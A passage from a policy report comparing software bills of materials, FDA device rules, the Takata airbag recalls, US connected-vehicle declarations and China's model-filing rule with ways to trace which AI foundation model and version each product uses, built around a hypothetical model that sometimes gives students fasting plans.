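The Log4j flaw had a number, CVE-2021-44228, in a public catalogue that security teams around the world already used. An organisation with an SBOM could automatically match the components listed in it against that catalogue. Sellers can also use machine-readable advisories to tell customers whether a catalogued flaw affects a particular product.

AI models have no equally settled register. The G7's list includes a field for known vulnerabilities, but its example is a link to the provider's own security page, so Heron would decide which of its model's behaviors count as flaws. The OECD's database is independent, but it collects incidents rather than flaws, and its entry on Kumma linked the match-lighting answer to the wrong model. Two research teams could also describe the same weakness in Heron 4 so differently that nobody would notice it was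 the same one. Until someone runs a shared register with stable numbers, the district can use a declaration to find out which products use Heron 4, but it will have to learn of the problem from the news.

### Repairs from a distance

Once the flaw is known, a rented model is easier to repair than Log4j was. Apache could publish a new version, but each organisation had to install it on its own systems, and the Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Heron runs its model on its own servers, so it could protect all six products the same day by withdrawing the September release or adding a filter in front of it, even if the products' makers did not know about the flaw.

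Heron could also quickly redirect requests to a newer model, as Google does, and every SBOM that named the old one would then need a correction. SBOMs are based on the assumption that a component stays the same until someone installs a new one. A rented model can change without an installation, so the district would want the supplier's dated notices as well as Pencilcase's list.

The filter model is much more like Log4j. OpenAI cannot replace the copy on Pencilcase's server and may not know that it exists. If researchers found a way to get harmful questions past that version, only Pencilcase could fix the app. An SBOM would work as intended here, because Pencilcase has the file, the hash identifies it, and it doesn't change until Pencilcase replaces it.

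### Flaws that come in degrees

Suppose the researchers got a fasting plan from Heron 4 in 2 per cent of their attempts. Pencilcase's system prompt, which forbids dieting advice, lowers the rate to 0.5 per cent. Its output filter then catches nine in ten of the remaining plans, leaving 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. Another of the six apps has no such instruction or filter, so it produces a plan in 2 per cent of attempts, 40 times as often as Pencilcase, even though both apps' declarations name the same release of the same model.

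The maker of Pencilcase might try the question 100 times, see no fasting plan and report that the flaw does not affect its app. If the failure occurs in one in 2,000 attempts, the maker would see none in 100 attempts about 95 per cent of the time. It would need about 6,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

The same version of a software component can also be harmless in one system and disastrous in another. Some organisations made Log4j safe without upgrading it, by deleting the one file that contained the dangerous code. An engineer could tell whether a system was safe by looking for that file. But a repair to Heron 4 might only reduce the rate from 2 per cent to 0.3 per cent, and someone would have to decide whether that was good enough for 14-year-olds.

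The district would therefore learn very little from a plain "affected" or "not affected". It would need the failure rate in each product, the number of attempts that rate is based on and the settings in use at the time. The G7's field for security metrics could hold these figures, though the agencies' example is resistance to manipulation by outsiders, not how often a product gives a child a bad answer.

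## Component tracking in medical devices

A school district can get a component list only if a seller agrees to provide one, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require one from the makers of many medical devices and reject a device submitted without it. Some of these devices now contain foundation models, such as UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc's maker announced in June 2026 what it called the first FDA-cleared medical software in which a large language model interacts directly with patients.

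The FDA's rules apply only to software that counts as a medical device. Congress excluded software for maintaining a healthy lifestyle from that category, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. A coaching app that makes no medical claims therefore files nothing with the FDA, and neither does Pencilcase.

### Labels, supplier records and patient tracking

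| Record | What it can find | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Unique device identifier | The maker, product and version | Anyone |
| Maker's component and supplier records | Which of the maker's devices contain a faulty part | The maker and FDA inspectors |
| Patient tracking | Who has a particular high-risk device | The maker, and the FDA on request |
| SBOM | Which software a connected device contains | The FDA, and customers if the maker shares it |

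The unique device identifier is a code on the label. One part identifies the maker and the model of device, and anyone can look it up in a public database. The other part holds details such as the lot, serial number and expiry date. A downloaded app has no physical label, so its maker displays the code on a start-up or "About" screen and includes the software's version number. UpDoc's database entry describes "UpDoc V1.0", a prescription device for managing insulin, according to *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review.

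The product code identifies the whole device and gives no information about its parts. UpDoc could replace its language model and keep the same code, because the FDA lets makers decide how much a device can change before it counts as a new version.

A part can be traced only through the device maker's own files. The FDA's quality rules require device makers to assess their suppliers and keep specifications for what they buy. Where applicable, a device maker must also have a written agreement that the supplier will notify it before making a significant change. Such an agreement would solve much of the problem of unannounced model changes. But a pacemaker battery maker has good reason to sign one because it has a few large customers, while a model supplier with thousands of customers may offer only its standard terms.

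The FDA also orders makers of some high-risk devices, mainly long-term implants and life-supporting machines used at home, to keep track of patients. The maker must be able to identify the patient within ten working days of an FDA request, though patients can refuse to give their details. If a pacemaker battery is faulty, the maker can look up which pacemakers contain it and then who has them. App makers can already identify who has their product through user accounts.

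In 2022, Congress required a software bill of materials (SBOM) for "cyber devices", which are medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Since March 2023, a company seeking permission to sell one has had to give the FDA this list of the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. The FDA recommends that makers also share the list with customers, but the law does not require it. A device already on the market needs no SBOM until its maker has some other reason to file with the FDA.

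### URGENT/11

Hospitals had no such lists in July 2019, when the security company Armis announced 11 flaws that it named URGENT/11. Six of them could let an attacker take control of a device over a network. The flaws were in IPnet, code that handles a device's network connections. Armis had found it in VxWorks, a Wind River operating system that runs many kinds of industrial and medical equipment. Wind River issued fixes, and device makers began checking which of their products used VxWorks.

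They then also had to check products without VxWorks. Armis's monitoring software flagged a hospital infusion pump as vulnerable, although the pump ran an operating system from another company, Enea. IPnet's original developer, the Swedish company Interpeak, had licensed the code to several operating-system companies before Wind River bought Interpeak in 2006. Some device makers still had the right to use the code, but without support.

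On October 1, 64 days after Armis's announcement, the FDA and CISA warned that IPnet might be in some versions of five other operating systems. By then, device makers had identified an imaging system, an infusion pump and an anaesthesia machine as affected, and the FDA expected them to find more. The FDA knew of no confirmed harm to patients. It asked device makers to work out which products were at risk and told hospitals to watch their networks for signs of an attack.

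Each maker published its own findings, so a hospital with equipment from dozens of makers had to keep checking dozens of websites. Armis also released a free scanner that recognised IPnet by its unusual replies to malformed network messages. Testers use the same kind of evidence to identify a hidden AI model, but it is more reliable for IPnet because no system prompt can change those replies. Hospitals still had reason to be careful with the scanner, since unexpected messages can disrupt an old device that may be connected to a patient.

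A hospital could have used a device identifier to learn that it owned the infusion pump, but not that the pump contained IPnet. An SBOM that listed only Enea's operating system, and not the components within it, could have been worse than none, because the pump would have looked safe to anyone searching for VxWorks or IPnet.

Finding the affected devices did not ensure that they were patched. In December 2020 Armis reported that 97 per cent of the affected industrial devices it had examined were still unpatched. The figure is a weak guide to hospitals because it covers industrial equipment and comes from a company that sells security monitoring.

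### Changes approved in advance

The FDA has traditionally reviewed a device at one point in time and expected it to stay much the same. AI devices change more often, so in 2019 the agency proposed the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. Congress wrote the idea into law in 2022.

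UpDoc has such a plan. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the plan lets the maker adjust default settings, add newly approved insulins, add dosing features, improve the interface and accept data in new ways. The FDA refers to six categories but lists these five. Six is probably a miscount, since another passage names the same five. None of them covers replacing a language model. The summary doesn't mention a language model, only a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)".

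The language model matters even though it probably doesn't choose the dose. UpDoc's software uses fixed rules to calculate insulin instructions from limits that a doctor has set. Innolitics suggests that the main risk is that the model extracts the wrong facts from the conversation. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the model records a blood glucose of 150, the calculator will base its instructions on the wrong number even though it works correctly.

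Under the FDA's (2025) clearance letter to UpDoc, the company needs a new clearance for any change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It must review any other change outside the plan and record it in its own files. The FDA did not write its rules with a supplier's changes in mind, and they work less well the less control UpDoc's maker has over when changes happen. The table assumes that UpDoc rents its model.

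| Change | When UpDoc's maker finds out | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| UpDoc's maker picks a new model | Before the change | It decides whether it needs a new clearance |
| The supplier retires the model | Weeks or months before | It makes the same decision, with a deadline |
| The supplier points an alias to a new version | Possibly afterwards | It makes the same decision after patients have used the new version |
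| The supplier alters the software around a fixed model | Possibly never | Nothing, unless UpDoc's tests reveal a difference |

The deadline could be a serious problem. The FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc, from September 29 to December 23, 2025. If a company needed a new clearance and had only Anthropic's minimum 60 days' notice, it could file the same day, wait as long as UpDoc did, and still lose its old model almost a month before it could use the new one. OpenAI's usual six months would leave about three months for choosing and testing a replacement. Filing also takes time, an average of 79 hours for this kind of paperwork, according to the form attached to UpDoc's clearance.

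UpDoc's maker could instead ask for a plan that covered model replacements. Suppose the plan allowed any new model that recorded blood glucose correctly in all of 3,000 test conversations. We could then say with 95 per cent confidence that such a model's error rate was below one in 1,000. But if 10,000 patients each reported one reading a day, a rate just below that limit would still produce about ten wrong readings a day. The FDA would have to decide how many were acceptable. UpDoc's present plan has "zero tolerance" for mismatches when the app imports data from other sources. That is a reasonable standard for copying a number from a glucose meter, but there is no guarantee that a language model would meet it.

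Such a plan would also work only if the maker could test the new model before patients used it. To do that, the maker would need a fixed version from its supplier or an open-weight model on its own servers. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) proposes repeating a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. Nightly tests could catch a large fault within about a day, but a small one might go unnoticed for much longer.

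In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, the FDA asked about changes that a model's developer makes. The options for handling these changes range from a note in the device maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Prior authorisation assumes that the supplier will wait for the FDA, or at least keep the old model running. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes a tension between change control plans, which need specific predictions, and AI systems whose changes are hard to predict.

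None of this is policy yet. The FDA says on its web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it is not proposing any rules or addressing whether it has the legal power to make them. The agency had received more than 500 comments by November, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be years away, as it was after the FDA's first AI discussion paper in 2019.

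### Which devices contain a foundation model?

The FDA publishes a list of AI devices it has authorised, which had 1,614 entries after an update in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). On the page that hosts the list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency says it "will explore methods to identify and tag" devices that incorporate foundation models, including large language models, so that patients, doctors and developers can recognise them.

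There is no sign that any tags exist yet. The FDA had announced the idea by July 2025, when *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* (Lenz, 2025) described tagging as a future step. In May 2026 Innolitics still called it "planned". The list has columns for the decision date, submission number, device, company, review panel and product code, but none for models. For now, the FDA only encourages companies to include model information in their public summaries.

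For *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026), the consultancy Innolitics searched the FDA's public records and compared them with research papers and press releases. By May 1, it had linked 14 cleared devices to foundation models.

| Evidence | Devices |
|---|---|
| The FDA summary uses the term "foundation model" | 2 |
| The FDA summary describes a related technique, such as a transformer | 4 |
| Innolitics inferred the link from other sources | 8 |

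The true number could be higher or lower than 14. Innolitics includes Paige Prostate, a cancer-detection tool, but notes that the product is older than its maker's foundation model and uses a different design. It leaves out a tool for detecting aortic dissection that industry press had linked to the same foundation model as two of the listed devices, and a heart-analysis product from Eko Health whose name on the FDA's list includes "Transformers". The FDA's summaries confirm only the two devices in the top row, both from Aidoc, which uses its own foundation model to read scans. More have followed. In September, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reported another clearance.

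UpDoc was not among the 14. On June 10, 2026, the Congressional Research Service told Congress that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device with generative AI. UpDoc's announcement came 15 days later. If it was about the December clearance, as Innolitics later assumed, such a device had been legal to sell for more than five months, and congressional researchers had no easy way to know. The FDA compiles its AI list mainly by searching public summaries for AI terms, so it could miss a summary like UpDoc's, which refers only to an "Agent".

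Companies have a reason to write summaries this way. Most AI devices reach the market because the FDA finds them "substantially equivalent" to an existing device, and stressing how new the technology is makes equivalence harder to argue. Innolitics believes that companies use familiar terms deliberately, both to ease the review and to avoid helping competitors. Innolitics advertises help with describing foundation models in a way that supports equivalence, so it is in a good position to know. A voluntary tag would therefore depend on companies disclosing a fact that some of them prefer to leave out.

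Even a complete set of tags would show only whether a product uses a foundation model, not which one. Aidoc's scanners and UpDoc's chat service would both get a tag, although Aidoc built its own model and UpDoc has reportedly rented models from other companies. A hospital that heard of a fault in one supplier's model would still have to ask every maker on the list whether its product used that model.

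### Facts for the doctor

Another part of the US health department, its health technology office, tried giving information directly to the people who use predictive tools. The office certifies electronic health-record software, which nearly all American hospitals use. Under a rule it issued in December 2023, certified software had to let users see, from January 2025, 31 facts about each predictive tool that the software company supplied, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. The facts include the tool's developer, its intended use, how representative its training data was, how well it performed in tests and how often the developer updates it.

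None of the 31 items covers which foundation model, or which version of it, the tool uses. A doctor could learn who built a risk-summarising tool and how accurate it is without learning that it runs on GPT or Claude. For a doctor deciding whether to trust a prediction, test results for the finished tool are more useful than the model's name, but those results would not help a hospital find every tool affected by one faulty model.

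In December 2025 the same office proposed removing the requirement as part of a deregulation package. The requirement had been in effect for less than a year, which is very little time to find out whether doctors used the information.

### What only the FDA would know

The FDA is considering confidential disclosure for foundation models in medical devices. Its discussion paper describes a "Foundation Model Device Master File", which a model supplier could voluntarily send to the agency. According to Hall Render, the file could cover the model's architecture, training data sources, known failures, safety guardrails and commitments about updates. With the supplier's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file in its own application without necessarily reading it. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc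 compares the supplier to a company that makes gel capsules for medicines, which may not want to reveal its ingredients to drug makers even though the FDA needs to know them.

A filing from the model's supplier would help FDA reviewers, who could check a device maker's account against it. The supplier could file once for dozens of devices and keep its secrets from competitors. The FDA would still judge the finished device and would not approve the model itself.

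Getting suppliers to take part is difficult. The FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics suggests that suppliers could use the files to attract customers who need FDA clearance. That might work for a supplier that wants medical business, but an open-weight model can end up in a device without its developer knowing or filing anything.

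Confidential filing could also help after a failure. Suppose researchers found that one model often misrecognized numbers spoken by patients with a particular accent. The FDA could search its files for devices that used the model, ask their makers to test them, and publish a warning. The files would have to be searchable by component, and the SBOM law requires only that makers submit a list. The lists would also have to be current.

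Patients, hospitals and independent researchers could not do any of this themselves. If the FDA missed a device or was slow to act, they would have no way to notice. The device maker might not know much more, since the supplier could send its file directly to the FDA. Confidentiality makes sense for training data and filter thresholds, but it is harder to justify for the model's name. In 2024 Healthcare IT News reported that UpDoc used GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud and several Google models, as Innolitics notes. The FDA's public record for the cleared app doesn't name any model, so a patient who wants to know which model it uses has to start from a two-year-old news story that may no longer be accurate.

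## Car recalls when one supplier's part is in many makes

A car buyer gets no parts list and usually never learns who made the airbag. American recall law requires companies to name a faulty part and its maker only after someone has found a dangerous defect. A similar rule for AI would require little of companies unless their products failed, but they would need records good enough to answer quickly if that happened. The largest recall in American history, of airbag inflators from the Japanese supplier Takata, tested this arrangement for more than a decade.

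### Who has to report, and what

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls under Part 573 of the federal transport regulations. According to NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), a carmaker is responsible for any safety defect in its vehicles, including defects in parts it bought from other companies. It must send NHTSA a report within five working days of determining that a defect affects safety. The first report must name the manufacturer, identify the vehicles and describe the defect. The carmaker can provide the number of vehicles, the estimated percentage with the defect, a chronology and a repair plan later if they are not ready.

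When another company made the part, the carmaker must give NHTSA that company's name, address and telephone number. If the carmaker doesn't know who made the part, it must name the company it got the part from. The supplier must name every manufacturer that bought the part to install in new vehicles or equipment. NHTSA can then compare the reports and ask any carmaker on the supplier's list that hasn't filed one why it hasn't.

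If only one carmaker uses the part, a single report from either the carmaker or the supplier is enough. If several use it, the supplier must report on the part and each carmaker on its own vehicles. Whoever runs the recall then sends NHTSA quarterly repair figures, normally for six quarters. Carmakers must also keep a list of affected owners by vehicle identification number, a code unique to each car, and record which cars they have repaired. A 2013 NHTSA rule requires certain manufacturers to let the public look up recalls by that number.

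The whole recall system costs industry about $85.6 million a year, according to NHTSA estimates summarised in PolicyRisk's *Vehicle Defect Reporting Gets OMB Nod*. About 240 manufacturers file 976 reports a year and spend 68,879 hours on the work. Even at $100 an hour, that time would cost less than $7 million, so most of the money probably goes on notifying owners, whereas an app maker could message its users for almost nothing.

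If these rules applied to AI, Heron would report the flaw in Heron 4 and list its customers, and Pencilcase's maker would report on Pencilcase. The school district with 40 AI products would no longer have to write to 16 makers to find out which products were affected.

### Eleven years of Takata recalls

An inflator is a metal canister that burns propellant to fill an airbag with gas. In some of Takata's inflators, the propellant burned too fast, and the canister burst and threw metal fragments at the people in the car. According to a U.S. House committee's timeline, *Takata Airbag Inflator Ruptures* (2015), one ruptured in a Honda Accord in Alabama in May 2004. Takata received photographs a year later, judged the rupture an anomaly and did not test any inflators. After three more ruptures in 2007, Takata began to investigate, and Honda started a series of recalls.

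| Honda's recall | US vehicles | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | 3,940 | Propellant made at about the same time as that in four ruptured inflators |
| June 2009 | 440,000 | Takata widened the range of suspect propellant |
| February 2010 | 379,000 | Doubts about all propellant from one press, and about replacement parts |
| April 2011 | 833,277 | A search for about 2,430 defective replacement inflators |
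| December 2011 | 273,419 | A ruptured inflator whose record named the wrong press |

During the second of these recalls, NHTSA asked Takata whether it had used the same propellant chemistry or production process in inflators for any other customer. TK Holdings (2016), a history that Takata's American subsidiary had to write for the agency, reproduces Takata's answer that it had supplied no "same or substantially similar" inflators to other customers because the housing of Honda's inflators was unique. This reason concerned the metal around the propellant and didn't address the propellant itself. NHTSA closed its investigation in May 2010, stating that there were no additional vehicles to investigate.

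Takata had in fact used the same ammonium nitrate propellant in passenger inflators since 2000. In April 2013 it reported a defect in some of those inflators to NHTSA and named six carmakers that had installed them. A model supplier could be similarly evasive by saying that no other product uses "Pencilcase Tutor" when the investigator wanted to know which other products use its base model.

The 2013 recalls were too small. In June 2014 Takata disclosed that the production records behind them might be incomplete, and carmakers had to expand their recalls. Mazda had recalled 149 American cars in 2013 and then identified 18,050. BMW's total rose from 42,080 to 573,935.

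By then inflators were also rupturing in cars that no recall covered, mostly in hot and humid places. Carmakers began regional campaigns along the Gulf Coast, but in August 2014 an inflator ruptured in North Carolina. NHTSA demanded a national recall of driver airbags that November. Takata refused, arguing that the data did not support one.

On May 18, 2015, Takata filed four reports acknowledging defects in 17.6 million driver inflators and 16.2 million passenger inflators in American vehicles. The next day, NHTSA's lookup tool still did not list the newly recalled cars. Owners who knew that an inflator type was defective could not tell from that alone whether their car had one, and each carmaker still had to file its own recall.

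The Takata recall grew to about 67 million inflators in vehicles from 19 manufacturers, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). Dealership Guy News' *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced* reports that more than 40 million vehicles were recalled and that NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States, with another 400 people injured.

### What caused the delays

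Missing or inaccurate component records caused some of the delay. Takata took 14 months to find that its records for the 2013 recalls were unreliable. Toyota began a regional campaign in June 2014 without knowing how many cars it covered, because it was still waiting for airbag serial numbers from Takata. Poor records also made recalls much too large. Honda could not be sure which cars had the 2,430 replacement inflators it recalled in 2011, so it recalled about 343 vehicles for each defective inflator.

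Better records would not have stopped Takata from concealing test failures. Some of its inflators ruptured in company tests in 2000, and it omitted or altered failed results in its reports to customers. In July 2007, while investigating the ruptures in Hondas, Takata told Honda there were "no issues noted" in its test reports, although one contained inaccurate data. Prosecutors accused three executives of falsifying reports from as early as 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Takata agrees to plead guilty and pay $1 billion* (2017). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties* records that the company pleaded guilty to wire fraud and that its penalties totalled $1 billion.

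It is hard to estimate how many years the falsified tests added to the delay. TK Holdings argues that the failures in 2000 had a different cause, which Takata's engineers had fixed by the following spring. It also argues that the carmakers' tests could not have predicted damage from years of humidity. Takata's lawyers wrote that account after the company had admitted other violations, so it deserves some suspicion. Even if the account is right about the chemistry, a carmaker that knew of the ruptures might have refused to buy the inflators, or at least have worried sooner.

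Companies also reported late. Takata admitted missing the five-day deadline in six recalls, according to NHTSA's *Fact Sheet* (2015), and agreed to a civil penalty of up to $200 million, with $70 million due in cash. Honda paid a separate $70 million fine for failing to report deaths, injuries and certain warranty claims. It had acknowledged omitting 1,729 claims of death and injury, not all of them involving Takata airbags.

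Much of the delay between 2008 and 2014 seems to have come from honest uncertainty about the cause. Takata's engineers blamed moisture in the factory, then a faulty press, then mixed-up batches, and only later concluded that years of heat and humidity could damage the propellant. Each recall covered the inflators that the theory at the time implicated, and then an inflator outside that group would rupture. Even with perfect records of which cars contained which batches, Honda would not have known which batches to suspect. A list of every carmaker that used the propellant would still have been valuable in 2009, because NHTSA could have asked the other carmakers to test their inflators.

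A shortage of parts held up repairs. Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014) reports that carmakers had repaired only about 6 per cent of the recalled vehicles by November 2014, and that Takata, the air bag supplier, warned that a national recall would worsen the shortage.

| Date | Repairs |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | 22.5% of 23.4 million airbags |
| December 2016 | 18% of about 69 million inflators |
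| January 2021 | About 50 million of 67 million inflators repaired or otherwise accounted for |

The first figure is from *Takata Recall Update*, the next from Claims Journal (2016) and the last from NHTSA. By 2016, carmakers had replaced 12.5 million inflators, more than twice as many as a year earlier, but the figure fell because the total they would eventually have to replace had roughly tripled.

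Finding the owners was difficult too. NHTSA reported that when two carmakers found a new address for a recalled car, 73 per cent of the time it was because the car had changed owners. In January 2015 a driver died in Houston in a Honda that had been recalled in 2011 but never repaired. Nearly 5 million vehicles still need new airbags, according to Dealership Guy News.

Carmakers report their own repair rates. Safe Home Alabama's *OIG Report on NHTSA Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls*, which summarises a 2018 audit by the transport department's inspector general, says NHTSA has the authority to verify these rates but did not do so. The audit also found that NHTSA's slow investigation of complaints may have delayed the expansion of the Takata recalls, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Agency Faulted for Delayed Action on Auto, Airbag Recalls* (2018). A regulator that receives declarations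 needs staff to check them and has to use its legal power to do so.

### From the vehicle number to the propellant batch

Investigators have to follow records through several companies to find a bad batch of propellant. The vehicle number identifies the car and its owner. The carmaker matches that number to the serial number of an airbag module, and Takata matches the module to an inflator. Takata's production records then show when a worker loaded the propellant, which batch it came from and which press made it.

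A rupture in Florida in August 2011 exposed a weakness in those records. Takata's electronic record listed the inflator's propellant as coming from a press called Gladiator 1, which nobody had linked to a rupture. But the inflator had two chambers, and the electronic system recorded only the batch in the main one. Only the other chamber had burst, and workers recorded changes to its propellant supply by hand. The handwritten sheet showed that the factory had switched to propellant from the suspect press, Stokes, 26 inflators before this one.

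Takata looked for other inflators with the same problem and could not rule out that there were more. It was confident that no Stokes propellant had got into the inflators made during four periods. Honda still recalled every inflator made while the Stokes press was in use, including those from the four periods.

A homework app would need a similar chain of records.

| Car | Pencilcase | Who has the record |
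|---|---|---|
| Vehicle number and owner | The student's account | Pencilcase |
| Serial number of the airbag module | The identifier and time of each reply | Pencilcase and Heron |
| Type of inflator | The model and its version | Pencilcase has the name; Heron can confirm it |
| Batch of propellant | The servers and software that handled the request | Heron |

The bottom row would have mattered for Anthropic's faults in 2025, when only some requests to a correctly named model went wrong. Like the inflator, Pencilcase has more than one part that can fail, so a log that records only the main model's version would miss a faulty filter model. The server should log both versions with every reply, because a person who updates a record by hand may do it too late, as happened with 26 inflators.

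Suppose Heron discovers that the release of September 10 writes fasting plans for students, and three companies have to work out whom to warn.

| Product | Version | Dates in use | Users to notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencilcase | September 10 release, logged with every reply | September 21 to November 30 | The 4,000 students whose questions about food the filter flagged |
| An essay coach | Heron 4 through an alias | Unknown, but after September 10 | All 25,000 users since that date |
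| A revision app | A model derived from the September 10 release | October 5 onwards | Unknown until the maker tests for the flaw |

Pencilcase gives a fasting plan in about one in 2,000 attempts, so if each of the 4,000 students asked one such question, about two of them received a plan. If the company still has the replies, it can find those students and speak to their parents. If it has only the filter results, it can message all 4,000, which is much better than alarming all 40,000 students who used the app that autumn. The essay coach's maker can't narrow down whom to contact in either way, for much the same reason that Honda had to recall more than 800,000 cars to find 2,430 parts.

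### Defects that rarely appear

Recall law already covers parts that nearly always work. In January 2014 Takata told NHTSA that 39 of its 4.9 million original driver inflators had ruptured, or about one in 126,000. For a later design the figure was two in 13 million. Most of those airbags had never deployed, so the risk in a crash was higher, but NHTSA still did not need to show that a typical inflator would fail. So a flaw that gives one student in 2,000 a fasting plan is not too rare for a recall.

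A defect is harder to define in a model than in a car part. An inflator that throws metal at the driver is defective in any car, but a fasting plan that is dangerous for a fourteen-year-old with an eating disorder is appropriate for an adult having surgery the next morning. A recall rule for AI would have to define defects by use, such as "gives dieting plans to children", and Heron might not know which of its customers have child users.

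### Withdrawing a model

Because Heron runs its model on its own servers, it could withdraw the September release the same day, without replacement parts or dealer visits. A supplier can also cut off a single customer, as OpenAI did to the maker of the Kumma bear.

The speed has a drawback, because every product built on the model changes at once. Suppose a hospital uses Heron 4 in an app that tells patients how long to fast before an operation. If an update to Heron blocks all fasting advice to protect Pencilcase's students, the hospital's app stops working that day, even though nothing was wrong with it. A car owner can decide whether to risk driving until the repair appointment, but the hospital can't put off the change.

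A hurried replacement may also have faults. In April 2011, Honda recalled defective inflators that mechanics had installed as replacement parts, some of them during an earlier recall. When a flaw is dangerous but limited to certain uses, Heron could first add a filter for the affected products and give everyone else time to test a new release. It can do that only if it knows which products use the model and what they are for, which is a good reason to have product makers tell their supplier.

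Carmakers can recall airbags before they burst, but withdrawing a model does not undo the harm it has already done. Once Heron has fixed its model, the people who still need attention are those who already have a fasting plan on their phones. Pencilcase can identify them from its logs, if it hasn't deleted them, but not from a declaration of which model its product uses.

Recall law fails at an earlier step for open-weight models, because the supplier can't identify everyone who has a copy, whereas Takata knew which carmakers it had sold to. Some copies will be inside derived models with other names. The supplier can publish a warning and a corrected version, but it can't delete the old copies or make anyone install the new one.

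Once a product maker receives the warning, it can protect every user at once by replacing the copy on its own server. Only models stored on users' phones or toys would have to be replaced device by device, as cars are repaired one at a time. Finding the product makers is therefore the difficult task. A regulator could use a register of model declarations to find them, much as a supplier's customer list is used in a car recall. The regulator would still miss anyone who runs a copy privately and any maker that declares the wrong model.

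### A declaration for the government only

American carmakers also have to declare components before anything goes wrong. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, issued a rule that bans certain connected-vehicle hardware and software from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The rule took effect that March. According to the eCFR, the official online text of federal regulations, it is meant to protect national security and covers parts that directly enable a car's communications and software that directly enables automated driving.

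According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's overview, the rule applies to vehicles under 10,001 pounds. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. Companies that comply with the bans must submit a Declaration of Conformity every year, and carmakers must submit theirs at least 60 days before importing or selling the vehicles. In it, they confirm that they have checked their supply chain and made no prohibited deals. On the U.S. Department of Commerce form, they also link each make and model to the hardware or software concerned.

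The declaration goes to the government, not to the car's buyer. The agency can ask for more information, and a company may use an outside assessor to prepare its answers. Sending the declaration to the government makes sense because officials can investigate a foreign supplier more easily than a driver can. It also spares carmakers public embarrassment, which the disclosure rule that officials discussed for Chinese AI models was meant to cause. But the carmaker may have to rely on what its suppliers tell it, and an outsider who suspects a false declaration can't see it to compare it with the car.

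A carmaker must correct its declaration if it finds an error that could mislead the agency about where the software comes from. A software update alone does not require a new declaration, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. This makes sense for identifying the supplier, which usually stays the same through many updates. The same approach would work for declaring a base model such as Composer's, but it would not help Pencilcase find the students who used Heron 4's September release, because the declaration would not record when the version changed.

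## China's rule that apps display their model's name

AI apps in China are supposed to show users the name of their model and a number from an official list. This is much closer to a public model declaration than the declarations American carmakers make to the government about certain components, which drivers never see. The Chinese rule is part of a government approval system that also controls what chatbots may say.

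### Filing a model and registering an app

Seven Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. The Measures took effect that August and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China (Cyberspace Administration of China, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023). They exempt companies that only research AI or use it internally.

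Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator (Xie and Zhao, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, Han Kun law firm, 2023). Officials evidently apply the phrase to much more than political forums. Apps that have gone through the system include a dictionary, a ride-hailing company's customer service and a household appliance maker's assistant.

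The regulator's notice of November 20, 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, describes two procedures. A company offering its own model to the public files it with the national regulator and receives a filing number. A company whose app directly calls a model already on file registers the app with the regulator's local office and receives a launch number.

According to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026), which comes from a consultancy that sells help with the process, Pencilcase could use the simpler registration if it rented a filed model and added only its own prompts and interface. It would probably need a full filing if it trained the model further or ran an open-weight model on its own server. If Heron had never filed Heron 4 in China, Pencilcase could not register at all. The guide advises companies to allow several weeks to several months for registration.

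Filing works much more like applying for a licence than sending in a form. According to an official guide from the city of Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the provincial office reviews a company's documents and tests its service, and the national regulator then reviews both again. A company that fails has to revise its documents or change the model and reapply.

### What users see and what officials see

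Under the regulator's notice, live apps must state which filed or registered service they use, including the model's name and the filing or launch number, in a prominent place or on the product details page. The notice does not require the version or any of the safety configuration. Pencilcase's whole declaration could therefore read "Model: Heron 4", followed by the launch number. A school district could find the apps that use Heron 4, but it couldn't tell which of them use the faulty September release.

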